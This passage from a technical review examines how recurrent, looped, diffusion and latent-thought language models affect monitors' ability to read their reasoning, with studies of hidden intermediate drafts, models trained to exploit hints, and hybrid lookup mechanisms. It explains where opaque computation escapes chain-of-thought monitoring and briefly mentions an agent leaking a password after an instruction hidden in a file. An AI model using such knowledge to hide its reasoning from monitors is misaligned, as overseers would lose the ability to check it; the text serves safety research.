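In DeltaNet, the same change makes swaps possible. Its update multiplies the state by I - b k kᵀ, where b normally lies between 0 and 1. If b can reach 2 and the key k is (1, -1)/√2, this becomes

I - 2 k kᵀ = [0 1; 1 0]

which exchanges two numbers. Passing three coins round in a circle takes two swaps, so it needs two such matrices per token. DeltaProduct, a later design by Siems and others, applies several per token. Grazzi and colleagues proved that products of these matrices, in a model with enough layers, can do anything a finite-state machine can. They also trained models with the wider range of eigenvalues at up to 1.3 billion parameters, and these matched the originals on ordinary text.

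Since these updates still merge in pairs, a model gains state tracking with only a modest increase in depth, but it has less need to write the state down. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026) proves this for a small task. The model reads a string of bits and then a position. The answer is yes if either the bit at that position is 1 or the string contains an odd number of 1s, but not both. For 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the string has three 1s, so the answer is yes.

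A hybrid with one DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer without writing notes first, because the DeltaNet layer keeps the tally and attention looks up the bit. With attention alone, the model must write notes whose length grows as a power of the input's length. A DeltaNet alone fails unless its state has room for nearly the whole string. These proofs assume that models store numbers with fixed precision.

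The practical equivalent might be an agent that lists everything that happened while a user was logged in. A hybrid could track logins without writing out the steps, so a monitor would see the list but not how the model produced it. This loss is real but narrow, because an arbitrary finite-state machine may need a separate number in the state for each of its possible situations, which makes the method much better suited to bookkeeping than to open-ended planning.

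### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma, the Google model that Engels and colleagues studied, carries much more hidden information between steps. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes along the current tokens and, for each position, an average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7 and "dog" 0.3, the visible token shows only one of them, but the average is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog".

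The model's opaque depth is 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between revisions and 23,571 if people can. These depths are 28.6 and 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 transformer (21,235). The larger figure is a worst case, because the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

To find out which figure is more accurate, Engels and colleagues removed information from the vectors. In one test they kept only the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at each position, and in another only those above 0.03. They replaced all other probabilities with one constant value. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests stayed the same in both cases, so the model seems to need only information that a short list of words can express.

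A list of words is useful only if the words make sense. On 800 user prompts, at least 85% of the tokens above the 0.03 cut-off were recognisable guesses at the final text, even in the earliest revisions. The researchers counted a token as recognisable if it matched or resembled the final token at that position or within ten positions on either side. This test is generous, since a common word like "the" will often match a neighbour by chance. With the eight-token rule, many tokens fitted no category, especially late in the process, when the model already gave its first choice a high probability.

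When monitors had to infer facts about a model's behaviour from its written output, they did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. This may be partly because long answers span many blocks, and the model passes information from one block to the next as ordinary text.

The order of the reasoning is harder to recover. When asked to say how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 before explaining the answer, the model first wrote 9, worked through the explanation and then changed the 9 to 8. Someone who reads only the finished text would think the answer came first. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but replace any final digit 3 with the word "Gold". It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next terms and then overwrote it. The 3 was necessary for the calculation but does not appear in the output, so a monitor would need the intermediate drafts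 to see it.

Under Redwood's standard, DiffusionGemma still counts as deep, because the averaged vectors never acquired a meaning of their own from human text. Sheffield and colleagues also predict that translating such vectors will work less well as models grow. Engels and colleagues partly share this concern, warning that their result relies on a design that pulls the vectors towards word embeddings, and that heavy reinforcement learning could make the vectors more opaque. The experiments are good evidence for the lower figure in DiffusionGemma, but developers would have to repeat them for each new model.

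### Looped models

Loops can add a lot of nominal depth without much new computation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school mathematics problems and compared the activity in each loop with that in the 128th. The activity quickly settled into a fixed cycle in three of the models (Huginn, Parcae and a converted Llama) but kept drifting in the fourth, Ouro.

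In a two-layer example of such a cycle, the first layer halves a number and adds 3, and the second halves the result. Starting from 0, the layers output 3 and 1.5, then 3.75 and 1.875, and approach 4 and 2. Each layer settles at its own value, so later loops repeat almost the same pair. Attention patterns also settle, and Blayney and colleagues prove that they must once the activity stops changing.

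The cause seems to be mainly the design. Randomly initialised models that received the original input again at every loop were stable with most types of normalisation, while those that didn't were always unstable. In the trained models, each loop often repeats the stages that an ordinary transformer goes through once, from mixing information across tokens to refining the next-word prediction.

If a model has settled after ten loops, 100 more won't advance its reasoning much, so opaque depth would overstate the danger it poses. A developer could, however, train a future model to keep making progress. An inspector can tell from a fixed cycle when the computation has finished, but not what it means.

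Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens to look for meaningful content in Ouro. The model applies its 48 layers four times, and its developers trained it to predict the next word at the end of every loop. With a lens aimed at the model's final output, Wang and Reid found only punctuation in the first three loops, but with lenses aimed at the end of each loop, they found meaningful content from the second loop onwards.

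When one prompt asked about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", "Italy" was readable in the middle of Ouro's second loop and again in the third, but no lens could follow it between them. At the end of each loop, Ouro converts its results into a form close to output words, and the next loop rebuilds the concept from them. An edit therefore has to continue through all the remaining loops, or the model restores the original. Huginn isn't trained to do this, and a lens can read ahead only about two rounds of its loop. But a lens for one round works almost unchanged in the others, because every round uses the same weights.

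Looped models are therefore readable, but reading them takes more work than reading an ordinary transformer. Ouro also suggests that developers can limit the loss of readability by training a model to produce sensible words after every loop, which gives inspectors regular points to examine. These points wouldn't meet Redwood's standard, because gradients pass through them during training.

### Chains of hidden thoughts

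Coconut and CODI are methods for replacing written reasoning with vectors, or "hidden thoughts". At each step, the model feeds its last layer's output back in as the next input, without choosing a word. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters to use six hidden thoughts. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no hidden thoughts.

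On arithmetic problems, the thoughts did matter, and they were often readable. One problem involved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. When the researchers translated each thought into the ten nearest words, the numbers 30, 40 and 70 appeared in the right order. Across models, they recovered a complete correct solution for 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly, and less often when the answer was wrong. They also built a method that doesn't need the solution in advance, which proposes a step and checks whether the thought changes as expected when the numbers in the question change. It found a verified line of reasoning for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

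Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, show why such readings can mislead. They trained a control model the same way as Coconut, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the recurrent thoughts. Correct intermediate results appeared at the positions of these tokens more often overall than in CODI, so the pattern isn't a sign of recurrent reasoning. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy on arithmetic.

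| Model | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without recurrence | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut with a disrupted training order | 30.8% | 39.1% |

Coconut depends heavily on its thoughts, and the control hardly does. In the last model, the thoughts make the answers worse. In a graph puzzle, Coconut's accuracy barely changed (98.0% against 97.8%). Aswal and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat the thoughts as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation" until an intervention shows what they do.

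The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. Both find that the thoughts matter for arithmetic but hardly at all for logic puzzles. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's check shows that a thought responds to the question. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the thought in the way the translation implies, which an auditor would also need to know.

Neither study provides much evidence about long hidden reasoning. Six thoughts is a short sequence, and Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions, which probably encourages readable steps. If a model learned to use 1,000 thoughts through reinforcement learning alone, training would put much less pressure on those thoughts to stay close to words.

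### Catching a model that relies on a hint

A monitor may not need to follow the reasoning if it can detect the behaviour it is looking for. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested this by adding a hint such as "I think the answer is 60" to a question and counting the model as relying on the hint if its answer changed to 60. They trained models with 1 billion parameters to exploit hints, then compared models that answered directly, models that reasoned in words and models that reasoned in vectors.

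How a model reasoned mattered less than the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals. The most consistent monitor was a probe on the model's activity at the answer, which worked for every type of model. Written reasoning helped in mathematics, where the steps might lead to 50 while the model gives the hinted answer, 60. It helped less with common-sense questions, where many explanations fit the same answer. Translating the hidden thoughts into text and training a monitor on that text closed the gap in mathematics but not on common-sense questions.

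This is encouraging for monitoring hidden reasoning, but copying a hint takes very few sequential steps. The concern about opaque depth is that a model could work out a long plan without writing it down, and hints don't test that. Ferreira and colleagues also trained their probes on labelled examples of the behaviour, which nobody would have for an undiscovered kind of deception.

### Which kinds of state threaten readable reasoning

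The linear state in Mamba and Gated DeltaNet does not seriously threaten readable reasoning. It adds only moderate depth, and the original Mamba relies on written reasoning as much as a transformer does for hard state tracking. Saving a Mamba layer's state and loading it back into the same layer for a later conversation doesn't change this, because it has the same effect as a longer text. Negative eigenvalues and DeltaProduct would let models track more information in their state without writing it out, so monitors of such models should read the state as well as the text.

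Looped models need closer attention the more loops they run and the more the later loops still contribute. Two loops over half as many layers are no cause for alarm, but dozens of loops that keep making progress would be, as would loops that share a cache across positions in the text.

Nonlinear feedback that runs along the whole text is the greatest threat to readable reasoning. A model can create this feedback by feeding its last layer back into its first, storing vectors in a long-term memory that its early layers read, or exchanging vectors with other models. Researchers have read parts of such systems, but only where the chains were short or the design kept the vectors close to words. Until someone does the same for a capable model with long chains and heavy reinforcement learning, developers who adopt this kind of recurrence should assume they are giving up much of their ability to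 read the model's reasoning.

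## What explicit-state models cost in capability, and which are in use

Linear recurrence carries little risk of making a model's reasoning harder to read, but it makes the model worse at exact recall. A state of fixed size can't hold a word-for-word copy of an arbitrarily long text, and purely recurrent models struggle to repeat a passage or look up a phone number in their input. Most developers who adopt recurrent layers therefore keep some attention layers, so anyone inspecting these models has to read two kinds of memory.

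### Why a fixed state limits exact recall

Suppose a model's state can take only four values, and the model has to repeat strings of three letters, each A or B. There are eight such strings. Once the model has read a string, its answer depends only on the state, so it can give at most four different answers and must get at least half of the strings wrong. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general version. If the state has N possible values and all strings of L symbols from an alphabet of D are equally likely, then

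chance of an error ≥ 1 - N / D^L

Each extra symbol the model has to remember multiplies the number of possible strings by D, so the state needs about log₂ D more bits. The proof holds for any update rule and any number of parameters.

In practice, recurrent models fail long before they reach the capacity of their state. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, trained a Mamba-2 model with 8 billion parameters. Its state holds about 59 million numbers, which at 16 bits each would have room for roughly 50 million tokens. But when the model had to look up phone numbers in a phone book, it began to give wrong ones once the book was longer than about 500 tokens. A transformer trained on the same data was nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of the longest text in its training.

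Part of the difficulty is that a recurrent model has to select what to store before the question arrives. Jelassi and colleagues trained small models on two versions of a lookup task. Recurrent models did badly on texts longer than those in training when the search term came after the text, but were perfect when it came first, because they could store the term and ignore everything that didn't match. Naming the person before the phone book also helped Waleffe and colleagues' larger models, but those models still made mistakes at lengths well below 4,096 tokens.

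The wrong answers often had several digits in the right places. Waleffe and colleagues call this fuzzy memory. Someone inspecting the model may face the same problem, since no tool can recover an exact number from a state that holds only an approximate one.

A transformer can copy a text by induction, matching the last few tokens to the original and continuing from there. This method fails if the same words occur twice with different continuations. Jelassi and colleagues used that weakness to check whether trained transformers copy this way. Repeated sequences of up to four tokens did not lower accuracy, but longer ones did, so the model was probably matching about five tokens.

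Transformers also learn to copy much more easily. In models of about 160 million parameters, they needed about a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent network. The advantage holds for models trained on ordinary text. A Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters beat a Mamba model with 2.8 billion at looking up numbers in phone books with at least 70 entries, even though Mamba predicts text slightly better than Pythia when the two are the same size.

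### How much capability recurrent models lose

On most short questions, explicit-state models do at least as well as transformers. After training on 3.5 trillion tokens, Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 model averaged 54.7% on 12 standard tasks, compared with 53.2% for the transformer. In an earlier comparison, after 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 scored 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and the transformer scored 46%. When the researchers left out the list of options and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves, the scores were 38% and 39%. Most of the gap came from Mamba-2's trouble connecting the right answer to its letter in the prompt. With more training, the gap on the usual format shrank to 1.4 points, but the phone book problem remained.

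Newer recurrent designs show the same split between standard tasks and extracting facts from text. Lahoti and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters, and their best version of Mamba-3 averaged 57.6% on standard tasks, compared with 55.4% for a transformer. On FDA, a test of extracting facts from documents, Mamba-3 scored 29.3% and the transformer scored 58.4%.

*Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) improves the update rule of Gated DeltaNet, in which a single number sets both how much of an old value to erase and how much of the new one to write. The new rule has separate gates for erasing and writing, with one value for each dimension, and it also lets each dimension fade at its own rate. This makes it harder to follow. With keys and values of 128 numbers, an inspector would have to track 384 gate values per head at every token, instead of two in Gated DeltaNet.

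The table compares models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Recall is the average score on six tests in which the answer is in the text.

| Model | Standard tasks | Recall, up to 2,000 tokens | One hidden item, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet-2, recurrent only | 53.11% | 29.88% | 97.8% |
| Gated DeltaNet-2, hybrid | 53.97% | 42.28% | 27.4% |
| Transformer | 50.86% | 38.07% | 0% |

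The purely recurrent model does best in the last column, but those texts are 8,000 tokens long, twice the length of the training texts, and developers normally train a transformer further on long texts before using it on them. The hybrid's attention layers also cover only the previous 2,000 tokens. In the recall tests, that window covered the whole text, so the hybrid's recall score shows what attention adds when the answer is within its range. The recurrent model's near-perfect score shows that a fixed state can retain one distinctive item over a long text, but the model scored only 38% at 4,000 tokens when it had to tell several similar items apart.

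Bouhadjar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with small models on artificial grammars, where softmax attention outperformed recurrent models because its memory grows with the text. Better update rules have improved recurrent models' recall, but they still do worse than softmax attention in these comparisons.

### Why a few attention layers are enough

A hybrid needs only a few attention layers to recover what a recurrent model loses. Waleffe and colleagues varied the share of attention layers in small models and got the best predictions at about 8%. Their 8-billion-parameter hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 4 attention layers and 28 MLPs. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. They predicted that it would generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer when the context is long. A version trained on longer texts made no mistakes when looking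 up numbers in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. *Jamba* (2024), which described another early hybrid, found no substantial difference between using three and seven Mamba layers for each attention layer.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, explain why so little attention is enough. They found that transformers and recurrent models both look up information in two steps, using only a few heads in the model. In a multiple-choice question, a "gather" head first collects the content of each option at the option's last token, usually a line break. At the end of the prompt, an "aggregate" head in a later layer then compares these summaries and copies the letter of the right option.

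In a copy of Llama-3.1-8B cut to about half its size, disabling one gather-and-aggregate head lowered the MMLU score from 66% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Scores on general-knowledge tests didn't change. Forcing the heads to attend only in the gather-and-aggregate pattern left MMLU accuracy the same, so the pattern accounts for how these heads do the task.

Recurrent models use the same two steps but carry them out less precisely. Their versions of these heads also pick up neighbouring tokens, and the models need more such heads. In the cut-down models, the transformer kept 98% of its score with one aggregate head, while a Mamba model needed four to keep 86%. Arora and colleagues had found a different mechanism in Mamba, in which the convolution joins a key to its value. Bick and colleagues attribute the different findings to the small models and artificial tasks in Arora and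 colleagues' work.

They also tested the explanation by adding attention back to a recurrent model they had trained to imitate Llama layer by layer. The model scored 33% on MMLU, and replacing one of its layers with Llama's original attention layer raised the score to 50%. Most of this gain came from a single head. Replacing any other layer made little difference or lowered the score. The hybrid Zamba2-7B had learned to rely on attention for the second step, and disabling nine of its attention heads lowered its score from 64.3% to 34.9%, although all the recurrent layers still worked.

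Because of this concentration, someone who wants to know which part of a document determined an answer could start with a few heads. These heads matter for lookups, but the same experiments show that general knowledge is spread across many layers.

### Which models are hybrids

Several developers of open-weight models now use hybrids. According to *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer. The 27-billion-parameter version has 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0-H models use Mamba-2 and have only four attention layers out of 40.

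Moonshot's Kimi Linear also has three recurrent layers for each attention layer, and its later Kimi K3 uses a DeltaNet variant too. The design has spread to other companies. In *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？*, the Chinese journalist 李 (2026) traces parts of GLM-5.3-Flash to both Kimi and DeepSeek. In that model, 34 of the 45 layers appear to use Kimi's recurrent design, again about three quarters.

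Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 is a hybrid too. Hatamizadeh and colleagues at Nvidia describe the related Nemotron 3 Nano design as a mix of recurrent layers, mixture-of-experts layers (MLPs of which only a part runs for each token) and a few full-attention layers. They trained three models of this type, each with 31.6 billion parameters, that differed only in their recurrent layers. The model with Gated DeltaNet-2 layers averaged 62.7% and the one with Mamba-2 layers averaged 60.1%, so the choice of update rule still matters when attention can reach the whole text.

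MiniMax, another Chinese developer, went from a hybrid in its M1 model back to full attention in every layer of M2, released in October 2025. Its engineers explained that hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but did worse on complex multi-step reasoning at larger scale, and that the software for linear attention was less mature. The weaker reasoning at scale is a reason to be careful with the benchmark averages above, most of which come from small models and short questions.

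Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* catalogues the attention designs of 102 language models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish these details about their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models contain recurrent layers or in what ratio. The use of recurrent layers in open models therefore doesn't show that the most capable models have an explicit state to inspect.

### How the two kinds of layer share a lookup

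Zeng and colleagues show that the recurrent layers determine what attention looks up. Each of their prompts listed eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", then asked about one of them and supplied the start of the answer. After "The value of mango is", the correct next token was "wood".

They first cut off Qwen3.5-9B after different layers. The model could not find the right value until they included the attention layer at position 19, which they call the reader. They then studied each group of three recurrent layers between attention layers.

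The first group tracks the identity of each word. Without it, accuracy fell from 100% to 1%. Replacing it with a linear formula applied to each token separately restored every answer, but the model then predicted ordinary text much less well (perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7).

Zeng and colleagues call the group just before the reader the Address block. To test it, they took two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, such as one about a banana and one about ginger. They copied the block's output at the last token of the banana prompt into the ginger prompt and changed nothing else. The model then answered the banana question in 99% of cases, and in 97% and 98% when they reworded the prompts. Copying the output of any other group had no effect.

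The block builds the reader's query rather than the keys of the entries. The reader chose the right entry only about half the time when the researchers computed its query without the block, but was still always right when they computed the keys without it.

It does so from its recurrent state. The researchers ran both prompts up to the second-last token, copied only the states of the three Address layers, and then had the model process its own last token. This also redirected the answer in 99% of cases. Replacing the block's input at the last token had no effect.

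This is the clearest case so far in which editing a language model's recurrent state reliably changes a specific answer. The researchers left the cache and the other groups' states unchanged. However, they copied the whole state of three layers from a nearly identical prompt, so they didn't identify which numbers represent "banana". The prompts also repeat the key shortly before the answer, so the state has to carry it for only a few tokens.

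### When removing a block changes nothing

Removing the Address block from Qwen3.5-9B left accuracy at 100% with the main wording, but the reader's attention to the right entry dropped from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by about half. Two later attention layers still retrieved the answer, using a weaker signal from other recurrent layers. A removal test based on accuracy alone would therefore have missed the block's role in the lookup.

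The table shows how this changes across Qwen3.5 models, averaged over the three wordings. In the two largest models, the researchers removed or copied several blocks at once.

| Model | Address blocks | Accuracy after removal | Answers redirected by copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B, 3B active per token | 3 | 34% | 75% |

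In the models up to 9 billion parameters, the first reader influences the later ones, so one block can direct them all. In the two largest, different blocks direct different readers, and copying any single block does not redirect the model. An auditor could still redirect the 27-billion-parameter model, but only after finding five blocks spread through the network. If the number of blocks keeps growing with model size, this kind of analysis will take more work on the largest models, which matter most for safety.

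The mechanism seems to extend beyond Qwen. Zeng and colleagues fitted linear maps between the internal activity of Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0-H, then replaced the Address block of a 1-billion-parameter Granite model with the one from Qwen3.5-0.8B. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they left the block out. The replacement worked even though one model uses Gated DeltaNet and the other Mamba-2. Transfers between the larger models succeeded in one direction (94%) but only partly in the other (46%, compared with 75% for the intact model). Understanding lookups in one hybrid may therefore make them easier to understand in another.

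### What a hybrid leaves for the inspector

An inspector of a hybrid model can use the attention weights to see which entry the model looked up, and the recurrent state to see what it was looking for. If an AI agent reads a file of passwords and then reveals one, the attention weights could show which line it read, and the state just before the lookup might show whether the search term came from the user's request or from an instruction hidden in the file. A pure transformer's activations would also have to contain the search term, so the recurrent state mainly makes it easier to find.

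Adding attention layers removes other advantages of explicit state, because their cache keeps details that have faded from the recurrent state. If one layer in four uses attention, the cache is about a quarter the size of a full transformer's, but it still grows with the length of the text.

Ai2's recent *Introducing Olmicro* presents five small hybrid models suitable for testing these ideas. They have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters and come with training code and checkpoints from different stages of training. A fair comparison would also need matching transformers.

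### What the advantage would have to be worth

Hybrids match or beat transformers in most of the comparisons above and run faster on long texts, so developers have reason to adopt them even without a safety benefit. In Goomba Lab's essay, Gu argues that replacing most of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones makes it more efficient and better at predicting text. Lahoti and colleagues, who build recurrent layers, expect developers to use them mainly in hybrids. Developers would therefore give up little or nothing to get any interpretability benefit that survives in a hybrid.

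Without its remaining attention layers, Gated DeltaNet-2 scores 12.4 points lower on the recall tests but only 0.9 points lower on standard tasks. If a company answers a million questions about documents, earns $1 for each correct answer, and loses 12.4 points of accuracy by using the purely recurrent model, it loses $124,000. If a serious undetected failure would cost $10 million, easier inspection would have to lower the chance of one by about 1.2 percentage points over those million questions to make up for that loss. For questions that don't depend on exact recall, a reduction of 0.09 points would be enough. The prices are invented and the gaps come from small models, but the example shows how much the required reduction depends on the task.

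No experiment has shown that inspecting a recurrent state prevents any failures that inspecting a transformer would miss. Until one does, developers have little reason to accept the reduced capability of purely recurrent models in coding, legal work or anything else that requires exact quotation. Pure recurrence is easier to justify in a system that monitors a long stream of sensor data or conversation, where a summary is enough and bounded memory might be a safety requirement.

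Tools could reduce the loss in capability. Gu suggests that recurrent models could make up for poor recall by rereading a text, much as people look things up. A recurrent agent with a search function wouldn't need to remember a phone book, and each search would leave a written record of what it was looking for. An attention layer performs the same lookup without a written record, so researchers have to reconstruct the search term from the model's internal activity. Developers could use existing models to measure how much accuracy such an agent would recover and how much slower it would be.
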